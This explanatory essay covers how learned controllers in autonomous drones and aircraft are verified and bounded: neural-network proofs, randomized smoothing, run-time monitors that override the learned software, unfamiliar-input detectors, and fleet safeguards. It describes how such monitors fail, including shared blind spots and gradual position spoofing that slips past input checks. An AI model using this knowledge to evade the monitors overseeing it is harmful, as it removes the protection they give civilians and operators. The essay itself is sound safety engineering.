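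A smaller Army test in July 2026 did examine automatic targeting, in a drone called the Bumblebee that rams other small drones. Its developers are adding software that lets it find and attack them by itself. Operators and officials saw progress but thought the software needed more work before production, according to Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do*.

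### How long to test

Hegseth argued in a speech in January 2026 that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment" in military AI. The argument is worth taking seriously partly because the conditions of a war can change before a long test ends. Senior officers in the Mojave said that drone technology and tactics were changing almost daily. Fielding a system also reveals problems its makers would not have thought to simulate.

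An army that waits for a war before adopting autonomous drones may have too little time. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) argues that armies need years to build factories for the drones, train people to use them and reorganise units around them. He still thinks the Pentagon should modernise its testing and oversight instead of eliminating them. Soldiers won't use machines they don't trust, so weak testing could slow adoption. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Military Times that the force needs testing and training to learn a system's limits.

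People who want to field a new weapon sooner and people who want to test it longer can both be right, depending on the kind of failure. Suppose an army makes 1,000 engagements a month with an old weapon that hits the wrong thing 3% of the time, and a new weapon has a true error rate of 1% in snow. If the army spends another year testing the new weapon, it makes 240 more wrong engagements than it would have with the new one. But if it fields the new weapon everywhere at once and a thaw raises the error rate to 40%, it makes 400 wrong engagements in a month, 370 more than with the old weapon.

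The army can avoid much of this choice by fielding the new weapon only in snow, using the old one everywhere else, and continuing to test in mud. The U.S. Army moved faster with its new command network, which it began sending to another corps less than two months after the Mojave exercise, though two divisions had already experimented with it for more than a year (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Fielding a network quickly is easier to justify because its users usually notice when it is slow and can complain. With a weapon that chooses its own targets, someone has to find out what each strike hit and withdraw the weapon when the snow melts.

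## What can be proved about a neural network

However many missions testers fly, they try only some of the inputs that a network could receive. Verification tools use mathematics to cover every input in a stated set at once. If X is the set of inputs, Y the set of allowed outputs and f the network, the tool tries to prove:

For every x in X, f(x) is in Y

A verifier tries to prove that a network maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y. It may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y) or run out of time. A valid proof means that the network's failure rate inside X is zero. The proof does not cover inputs outside X, and someone has to choose X and Y.

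### Working out bounds by hand

Interval propagation is the simplest method. It sends ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values. Take a tiny network that sets a drone's climb rate y, in metres per second, from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its hidden layer has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Many networks use a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the designers want proof that the drone never descends faster than 0.2 metres per second, which means y must never fall below −0.2.

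1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU removes the negative part, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible y is 0 − 1 and the highest is 2 − 0, so y lies between −1 and 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit. Step 3 combined an h₁ of 0 with an h₂ of 1, but these can't occur together, because h₁ is 0 only when both readings are 0, and then h₂ is also 0. In fact y always lies between 0 and 2, so the drone never descends.

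Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges tightens the bounds. If the tool cuts the range of x₁ in half and repeats the three steps for each half, the lower bound rises to −0.5. With k equal slices it is −1/k:

| Slices of x₁ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.2 |
| 100 | −0.01 |

Five slices are enough for the proof. But if every input needs five slices, a network with five inputs needs 3,125 separate calculations and one with ten inputs needs nearly 10 million. Even a small photograph has thousands of inputs, so slicing every input this way is impractical for networks that process images.

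The tool can also split on a ReLU. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is x₁ − x₂ and y is 2x₂. Otherwise h₂ is 0 and y is x₁ + x₂. Neither value of y can be negative, so two cases give the exact lower bound. The other ReLU needs no split because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. In the worst case, though, a network with n ReLUs needs 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Practical tools depend on avoiding most of the splits.

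### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Reluplex is also the name of the verifier that Katz and colleagues built. They tried it on ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xu recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Its developers had stored these recommendations in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each had five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

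Reluplex searches for values that satisfy all the network's equations but violate the required property. It temporarily lets some ReLUs have the wrong output and repairs them one by one. Only after repairing a ReLU five times does it split on it, which means checking the active and inactive cases separately. Often it had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs before the bounds determined which case applied to the rest.

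The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching fast | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| "Strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for four | 4.6 days for the 41 |
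| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after an earlier "weak left", with large vertical separation | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |
| Never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |

The counterexample was an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft was distant and slow. This property failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later accepted the behaviour, which came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous recommendation. The requirement had been too strict, even though it could be stated in feet and feet per second.

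Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results were not strictly guaranteed. They also covered only the networks' recommendations, and did not establish that aircraft following that advice would avoid each other.

### The 2026 competition

Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results of an annual contest that runs every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. The whole set takes at most six hours, so a team that retrained a controller of this size could verify it again overnight.

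The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. It uses bounds that keep track of how values depend on one another, which avoids much of the looseness in the hand calculation, and splits cases where those bounds fall short. Results varied with the task:

| What the networks do | Weights and other parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems settled by the best tool |
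|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Judge the distance to a vehicle in artificial images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classify small photographs into 100 types | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of inputs that vary seems to matter at least as much as the network's size, although the rows also differ in other ways. The contributors had removed the photograph problems that a basic method could prove, so 80% understates what the tools can do on ordinary images.

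Proving properties of small controllers over wide ranges of speed and distance is now practical. For image classifiers with a few million parameters, most proofs cover only slight changes to a single picture. One set of problems in the competition, for example, tests whether a label stays the same when a camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns 0.00025 degrees. The 15-degree change in viewing angle that reduced accuracy in Shaya's radar experiments was 60,000 times as large as that turn.

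Training a network to be easier to verify also lowers its accuracy. One network in the competition's hardest image set labeled 83.5% of unaltered test photographs correctly. A verifier could prove that 66.0% would keep the correct label if every color value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

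The verifiers themselves can contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The organisers therefore want future tools to produce proofs that other software can verify. (The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers created it with an AI coding assistant in two months.)

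### Certifying a label by adding noise

Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size because it does not analyse their insides. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add random noise to each and have an ordinary classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. A small deliberate change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot change a label that leads by a wide margin. They proved that the label stays the same for every change smaller than the radius R:

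R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for full brightness.
- pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, or a lower bound on it.
- pB is the probability that it gets the second most common label, or an upper bound on it.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

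If σ is 0.25, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then:

R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = about 0.58

To compare a change with R, one squares the change in every colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A radius of 0.58 allows 100 values to change by almost 15 of 255 brightness levels each. If the change affects all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image equally, each can change by only about 0.4 of a level. Dusk or a large printed pattern on a vehicle's roof would change an image far more than this radius allows.

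The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and set the lower bound so that the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this took 110 seconds per image. A classifier with a σ of 0.25 labeled 67% of the photographs correctly, and 49% were correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Certifying a radius of 3 required more noise, which reduced the share labeled correctly to 44%, and only 12% were correct with a certified radius of at least 3.

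They also proved that this method cannot certify any larger set of changes without more information about the classifier. Researchers have since used other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). None of these certificates shows that the label is right. If a classifier consistently labels noisy pictures of a climbing frame as an armoured vehicle, that wrong label can get a large certified radius.

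### The controller and the vehicle together

A proof about one output doesn't show where a drone will be a minute later, since each output affects the next input. Reachability analysis models the controller and the vehicle together. It starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, bounds the controller's outputs for all of them, and uses the equations of motion to calculate every state the vehicle could be in one step later. It repeats this for each step and checks whether any of the sets includes an unsafe state.

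Loose bounds add up here too. Suppose a drone starts 40 to 42 metres from a fence, and every second its controller moves it closer by a tenth of the remaining distance. After one second, the true range is 36 to 37.8 metres. A tool that treats distance and speed as unrelated combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, and the longest distance with the lowest speed, and gets 35.8 to 38 metres. The drone never reaches the fence. After 20 seconds it is about 5 metres away, but the tool's range runs from 11.7 metres in front of the fence to 1.7 metres beyond it, so the tool can't rule out a crash.

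*Closing the Loop* (2026) tested a newer tool, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, in which a simulated system has to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. CLIPPER solved two of the largest problems, both of which an established tool, CORA, had left undecided. One involved an aeroplane whose state takes 12 numbers to describe, and the other involved attitude control, with a state of six numbers. A third tool, immrax, also solved both but took four to six times as long as CLIPPER, and CORA was faster than CLIPPER on some other problems. The analysis covered only separate moments in time, so it would miss a vehicle that crossed a boundary and returned between two steps. Reachability proofs are also subject to the simulation gap, because they hold only for the equations of motion that the tool uses.

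### Writing down what to prove

Perhaps the hardest problem in applying verification to weapons is that nobody can write a pixel-level specification of "combatant" or "surrendering". To prove that a drone never attacks a surrendering soldier, someone would have to state which combinations of pixel values show one, whether he is raising his hands, waving a cloth or lying wounded behind smoke. If anyone could write such a rule, developers could use it in place of the network. Whether a person is a combatant can also depend on facts that no single image shows, such as what he was doing an hour ago.

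Most of the competition's image problems avoid this by starting from a photograph that already has a label. A developer with 100 photographs of surrendering soldiers could try to prove that small changes to each would not change how the network classifies it. But those proofs would not cover the next soldier the drone encounters.

An image generator can partly avoid this problem. In the task with artificial images, a generator uses five numbers to draw the view from a car, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The verifier checks whether a second network estimates the right distance for every image the generator can produce within small ranges of those numbers. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The designers could state the requirement in terms of distance instead of pixels, but a proof covers only images the generator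 can draw. If the generator was trained on images without mud, the proof may not apply to muddy vehicles.

The objection holds for identifying people and targets, but much of a weapon's behaviour can be specified without referring to pixels. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that researchers define the requirements for learned controllers in terms of the states of a model of the vehicle. A designer can require that a drone never fly faster than 20 metres per second, never leave a stated area and never come within 10 metres of another drone. Designers can also enforce such limits in flight without proving anything about the network. If a drone mistakes a civilian truck for a target, a proven area limit would stop the drone from following the truck out of the area, but would not protect the truck inside it.

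Even these proofs depend on the sensors. If a drone's position estimate can be wrong by 50 metres, its designers have to prove that the estimated position always stays at least 50 metres inside the boundary. An enemy who interferes with satellite navigation may cause a larger error. Keeping a distance from other drones is easier to specify when all of them broadcast their positions, but avoiding people requires a detector that can find them, and the rescue software found nobody when it was tested in simulated low light.

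## Limits enforced while the machines operate

A developer who can't prove in advance that a network will keep a drone inside an area can add separate software that turns the drone back at the edge. This is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor overrides a learned controller when the controller is about to break a safety limit. The monitor doesn't have to fly well or find targets, so engineers can keep it small enough to check thoroughly.

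*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system rescued a human pilot. In May 2016 a student passed out in his F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system that prevents crashes into the ground, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The method also works when a neural network is flying, because the monitor needs no information about how the pilot or the network makes decisions.

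### A monitor and a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, a switch chooses between the learned controller and a backup controller that engineers trust. The software repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses equations of motion to predict where that action would take the machine.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
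4. If it could, the switch passes on the proposed action. If not, the switch passes on the backup controller's action.

The third step is necessary because a machine can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaching them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

Suppose a drone flies toward a fence at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor runs ten times a second, so the drone covers 2 metres between checks. At 43 metres, the monitor predicts that the drone will be 41 metres away at the next check, which still leaves room to stop, so it allows the learned controller to continue. At 41 metres, the prediction is 39, so the backup controller brakes at once and the drone stops a metre short of the fence. If the position reading were 0.3 seconds old, the drone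 would be 6 metres closer to the fence than the reading showed when it began to brake, and would stop 5 metres past it.

Control can also switch back and forth between the two controllers. Once the backup controller has slowed the drone a little, the monitor accepts the learned controller's next proposal, the drone speeds up again, and the backup controller has to brake again. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup controller in charge until the drone is well clear of the limit, but this keeps the learned controller out of use for longer.

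A cautious backup controller also restricts what the whole machine can do, because the monitor can allow only states from which that controller is known to recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) enlarges this set of states by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and choosing among them according to the situation. A controller trained by imitation ran the robot when no backup was in control, and the system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults.

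### Slowing down before the limit

A Simplex switch leaves the learned controller free until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier restricts it gradually. Let h be a number that is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit, and let ḣ be the rate at which h changes. The control-barrier condition is:

ḣ ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the machine may approach the limit. The maximum rate at which h may fall decreases as h gets smaller, and when h is zero it may not fall at all.

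For a vehicle nearing a boundary, h can be the distance d. If the vehicle approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at v metres per second, so ḣ is −v and the condition becomes:

v ≤ αd

With α = 0.5 per second, the vehicle may approach the boundary at up to 50 metres per second when 100 metres away and up to 10 metres per second when 20 metres away. A vehicle that always moved at the highest permitted speed would halve its distance every 1.4 seconds and never reach the boundary.

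But the machine has to be able to brake hard enough to follow the speed limit. Staying exactly at the limit takes a deceleration of α²d, which is 25 metres per second squared at a distance of 100 metres. The drone in the fence example can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 250 metres to stop from 50 metres per second. It would fly through the boundary even though it was within the speed limit at 100 metres.

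| Distance to the boundary | Speed limit, α = 0.5 | Speed limit, α = 0.2 | Highest speed from which the drone can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 50 m/s | 20 m/s | 32 m/s |
| 40 metres | 20 m/s | 8 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 20 metres | 10 m/s | 4 m/s | 14 m/s |

An α of 0.2 is safe for this drone from 100 metres inward, because it never requires braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. However, the drone approaches more slowly, taking 23 seconds at the highest permitted speed to get from 100 metres to 1 metre, compared with 9 seconds for a vehicle that could brake hard enough to use an α of 0.5.

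Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, account for braking and turning ability by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. Their system, Guardrails, takes h from the smallest safety margin found along that simulated path. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

Actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

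The pilot can be a person or software, and β is a constant that engineers tune. If β is 1, the backup manoeuvre makes up 5% of the command when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and all of it when h is 0.

### An aviation standard and its limits

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns run-time assurance into a set of requirements, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers usually refer to it by its number, F3269. It allows an aircraft to use software that nobody has certified by the usual methods, including learned software, if designers surround it with four trusted components:

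- An input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing a reported position with the aircraft's speed and its earlier positions.
- A safety monitor watches for behaviour that would take the aircraft out of a safe state.
- A recovery function, such as a climb or a return flight, keeps the aircraft within set bounds.
- A switch passes on commands from either the learned software or the recovery function, but never from both at once.

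Designers must also work out the system's coverage, the conditions in which both the monitor and a recovery function work. If the monitor is reliable in winds up to 15 metres per second but engineers have shown that the recovery manoeuvre works only up to 10, the coverage ends at 10. The standard forbids using the system outside its coverage. It also requires designers to measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, which would reveal the stale position in the fence example.

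A developer can change the learned software without repeating all the work on the trusted components. This would suit a team that retrains often, as Scaleout hopes to, but the benefit covers only the limits that the monitor enforces. A monitor that checks only the aircraft's position will not react if a new version is worse at recognising trucks. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for poor software.

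The false alarm rate needs a limit too, because people switch off safeguards that interrupt them. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its goals, after doing no harm and not interfering. They asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and concluded from these flights that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

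### Safeguards on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that has flown air-combat tests under the control of machine-learning software. Its automatic safeguard, which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot, according to The Air Current. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said the situation still looks bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improves.

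Programs from four developers flew the aircraft in the first tests, which began in late 2022. In September 2023, learned software flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, but officials kept the scores secret. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

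Safety pilots never had to disconnect the software during the dogfights, according to Kohler. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they didn't have to in the earlier flights either. The magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights, whereas Kohler says the team made its software changes over 21 test flights. Neither reports the number of automatic safety trips, so the public record doesn't show how often the limits held the software back.

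Even with unchanged software, 21 flights without a pilot stepping in would rule out only an intervention rate above 13% per flight, and the team changed over 100,000 lines of code. The simulator where the software learned had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added structural limits before the live flights.

Officials still saw no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The safeguards made it possible to test the software, but routine use requires meeting a much higher standard.

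Guardrails flew on the same aircraft in September 2024, limiting a human pilot instead of learned software. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, area and g-force. In one test he tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700, but the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 points as successes, though the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than their model predicted.

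Guardrails had other drawbacks. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the system began to act quite far above the floor, and it did not control speed, which fell rapidly in some tests. (Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software.) The earlier *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested control barriers on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network. The barriers kept the aircraft within its limits after the researchers tuned them.

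Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that learned software using live infrared sensor data intercepted a real jet 27 times in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a separate programme in which the test pilot school tried improved rules in April 2026 for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that users set. Neither account gives intervention figures.

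### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can measure altitude directly, but not whether a camera image resembles the training data. Developers can add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. One common method calculates the distance between the numbers an image produces inside the network and the numbers that training images produced.

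To compare detectors, researchers set the threshold so that each detector accepts 95% of familiar images. They then measure the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts, as *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) explains. A perfect detector would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 95%.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors with eight image classifiers, using unfamiliar images from within ImageNet's validation set. The best combination accepted 64.4% of these images as familiar. The classifier that did best on other collections accepted an average of 21.2% of the unfamiliar images in those collections and 65.0% of the ones from ImageNet. *ICONIC-444* (2026) also found that unfamiliar objects were hard to reject when they resembled familiar ones. In a test built around almonds, the detector with the best average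 results accepted 93.4% of the images of rye flakes and 79.4% of the images of blanched peanuts.

None of these images came from a battlefield, and detectors do better on inputs that look very different from the training data. Some test collections also understate detectors' performance because they label some familiar objects as unfamiliar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* used cleaned versions of 11 collections, and the average share of images that detectors accepted fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. But a detector would matter most in a weapon for the harder cases, where an unfamiliar object resembles a familiar one, such as a civilian truck that looks like an armoured vehicle.

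Suppose a fleet is about to make 1,000 engagements, 20 of them against unfamiliar objects, and its detector for such objects matches the best result on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. The detector raises an alarm for about 7 of the 20 unfamiliar objects and for 49 of the 980 familiar ones. About seven in eight alarms are therefore false, and the detector misses about 13 unfamiliar objects. If every alarm goes to a person, that person has about 56 requests to answer. If the fleet instead holds fire automatically after each alarm, it gives up 49 familiar targets to avoid about 7 strikes on unfamiliar objects.

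Developers could set the threshold to accept 99% of familiar images, which would cut the false alarms from 49 to about 10, but the detector would then accept even more of the unfamiliar ones. They could also require an alarm to persist over several images. This removes brief errors but delays the alarm, and it does not help with a truck that looks familiar from every angle.

### Limits on area, time, targets and number

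Commanders can also limit where a weapon operates, for how long, against which targets, and how many times it may strike. These limits don't depend on the machine detecting its own errors.

Suppose a drone wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, and an area has 50 such vehicles per square kilometre. If the drone searches 10 square kilometres, it examines 500 vehicles and produces about five false positives. Limiting the search to 2 square kilometres reduces this to about one. A time limit reduces the number of vehicles that enter the area during the patrol. If 30 arrive every hour, a four-hour patrol adds 120 vehicles and 1.2 false positives, while a 20-minute patrol adds ten vehicles and 0.1 false positives.

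If 50 drones are limited to two strikes each, they can't make more than 100 strikes, however badly their software fails. Limits on area and time also bound the harm, since people are safe outside the area or after the deadline as long as the limit holds. Designers can enforce these limits with parts that are separate from the recognition system, such as a timer or a counter that cuts power to the firing circuit.

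A limit on target type is weaker, because the machine usually has to recognise the type. A drone that may attack only armoured vehicles will still attack a truck if its network labels the truck as an armoured vehicle. The limit helps more when another sensor can partly check the label, for example by measuring the object's length with a laser. It also helps to permit only target types that few civilian objects resemble.

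These limits reduce coverage. An enemy who learns where the area ends can park just outside it. With 20-minute patrols, an army needs 12 drones, one after another, to watch a place for four hours. A drone that has used its two strikes can't attack a third vehicle.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, so it doesn't have to recognise the ground in a picture. A monitor meant to protect people has no stored map of where they are and has to find them with a sensor.

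Suppose a drone's monitor blocks any strike with a person within 50 metres of the target, and the monitor and the targeting software rely on the same detector to find people. If the detector misses 10% of people, the monitor misses the same 10%. In the simulated low light in which the rescue software failed, the detector would miss everyone, and the monitor would approve every strike even if its own code were flawless and fully verified.

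A second detector helps only if it finds people the first one misses. Smoke that blocks the view of one camera can also block the view of another. A heat sensor may help in smoke but miss a person in front of a warm wall.

ASTM allows the monitor and the recovery function to use only data that the input manager has checked. These checks work fairly well for positions and speeds. If a satellite receiver reports that a drone flying at 20 metres per second has moved 500 metres in one second, the reading is plainly wrong. An enemy can get around this check by shifting the false position by only one metre per second, which puts the drone 600 metres off course after ten minutes. The input manager has no comparable physical law for checking whether "no people present" is true.

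A safeguard that receives bad data can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its inertial navigation failed. Its designers therefore added hardware and software tests that keep it from acting when a system it depends on has failed, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

A further layer of protection can catch some of what the monitor misses. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a plan for a neural network to fly a wingman aircraft in formation. The plan includes a monitor to prevent collisions, separate safety trips, and a human pilot ready to take over at any time. It also restricts flights to clear weather and a fixed range of altitudes so the pilot can see the other aircraft.

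### Filtering extreme reports

In a network, a machine can also protect itself from what others send it. The five drones that averaged their estimates drifted toward a faulty one that always reported 100 metres. The weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, which Heath LeBlanc and colleagues analysed in 2013, prevents this by leaving out extreme values. Designers choose a number F, the most faulty neighbours that any working drone should be able to tolerate. In every round, each drone does the following:

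1. It sorts the values that its neighbours have sent.
2. It discards the F highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It discards the F lowest of those below its own value in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Take five drones that all exchange estimates of how far north of a road a vehicle is, with F set to 1:

| Drone | First estimate | After one round of plain averaging | After one round of W-MSR |
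|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 metres | 20.4 metres | 0.5 metres |
| B | 0 metres | 20.4 metres | 1.3 metres |
| C | 1 metre | 20.4 metres | 1.3 metres |
| D | 3 metres | 20.4 metres | 1.3 metres |
| E (faulty) | 100 metres | 100 metres | 100 metres |

Drone B, for example, discards the highest value, 100, and the lowest, −2, and averages 0, 1 and 3. After more rounds, all four working drones settle at about 1.3 metres. The average of their original readings was 0.5 metres. Filtering reduces accuracy slightly here because B, C and D also discarded A's valid reading.

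The working drones' estimates always stay within their starting range, here −2 to 3 metres, provided that no working drone listens to more than F faulty ones. To guarantee that the working drones also agree, the network must meet a further requirement. For any two separate groups of drones, at least one group must contain a drone that hears from at least 2F + 1 drones outside its own group, or three when F = 1. Five drones that all hear one another meet this requirement, because the smaller of any two groups has at most two members, each of which hears from at least three outsiders. Four drones don't, because they can be split into two groups of two, where each drone hears from only two outsiders.

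A network can have many links and still fail the test. Suppose there are two groups of ten drones, and each drone hears everyone in its own group and one partner in the other. One group estimates 0 metres and the other estimates 50. Every drone has ten neighbours, but it always discards its partner's value as an extreme, so the two groups never agree, even if no drone is faulty. Designers can fix this by adding links between the groups, but this adds radio traffic and gives an enemy more signals to detect.

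W-MSR's worst flaw is that it discards true reports that are unusual. If only one drone detects that the vehicle has driven 100 metres away, the others discard its report as they would a faulty one. W-MSR also fails if most of the drones make the same mistake, because the correct values are then the extreme ones.

### Different models, staged updates and isolation

Designers can make shared mistakes less likely by giving machines different models, trained on different data or using different sensors. Suppose a drone uses two models that each find 95% of targets and wrongly flag 1% of other objects, and it strikes only when both agree. If the models' errors are independent, the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the drone finds only about 90% of targets.

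Using two models helps less if they share some of their failures, as with the voting machines described earlier. KataGo remained vulnerable to cyclic attacks after researchers replaced its network with one of a different design, so a different design alone is weak evidence that a model will fail differently. The army also has to build, test and maintain two models, and each drone needs the power to run both.

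A staged update limits the harm from a bad new version. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, installs an update on 20 of them, and lets each fly three missions before the rest get it. If the update makes 5% of missions fail, the 60 trial missions have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, and about three of them will fail. If all 1,000 drones had received the update at once, three missions each would have produced about 150 failures. The trial has only a 6% chance of revealing a flaw that appears in one mission in 1,000.

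During the trial, the other 980 drones keep flying with the old version. If the update was meant to stop them from mistaking trucks for armoured vehicles in mud, the delay also leads to more mistaken attacks on trucks. The stages therefore have to be shorter when the old version is known to be dangerous, and the army needs a tested way to restore the old version if the new one is worse.

Isolation keeps a fault within part of the fleet. If an army divides 40 drones into four groups of ten that don't exchange target reports, a false report can mislead at most ten drones. But a true report also helps at most ten, so three groups may fly past a missile launcher that the fourth has already found. As a compromise, the groups can share a report only after a second drone has itself observed the object, though the launcher may move during the delay.

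### Rate limits and automatic pauses

A rate limit slows a failure so people have time to notice it. The 200 flawed machines described earlier together engaged 20 targets a minute and made 30 wrong engagements before recall. A limit of four a minute for the whole fleet would have cut the wrong engagements to six. It would also have cut correct engagements by four-fifths, which is unacceptable for a defence against a large missile attack.

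An automatic pause stops the machines when something looks abnormal, as CME's five-second halt did in the Flash Crash. Suppose a fleet normally reports an average of four targets a minute, and designers make it pause if it reports 12 in a minute. If reports arrive independently, normal variation will cause a needless pause about once every 18 hours. If a fault raises the average to 20 reports a minute, the pause has a 98% chance of starting within the first minute. A lower threshold of ten would react to smaller faults, but would stop a fleet that is working normally about every two hours.

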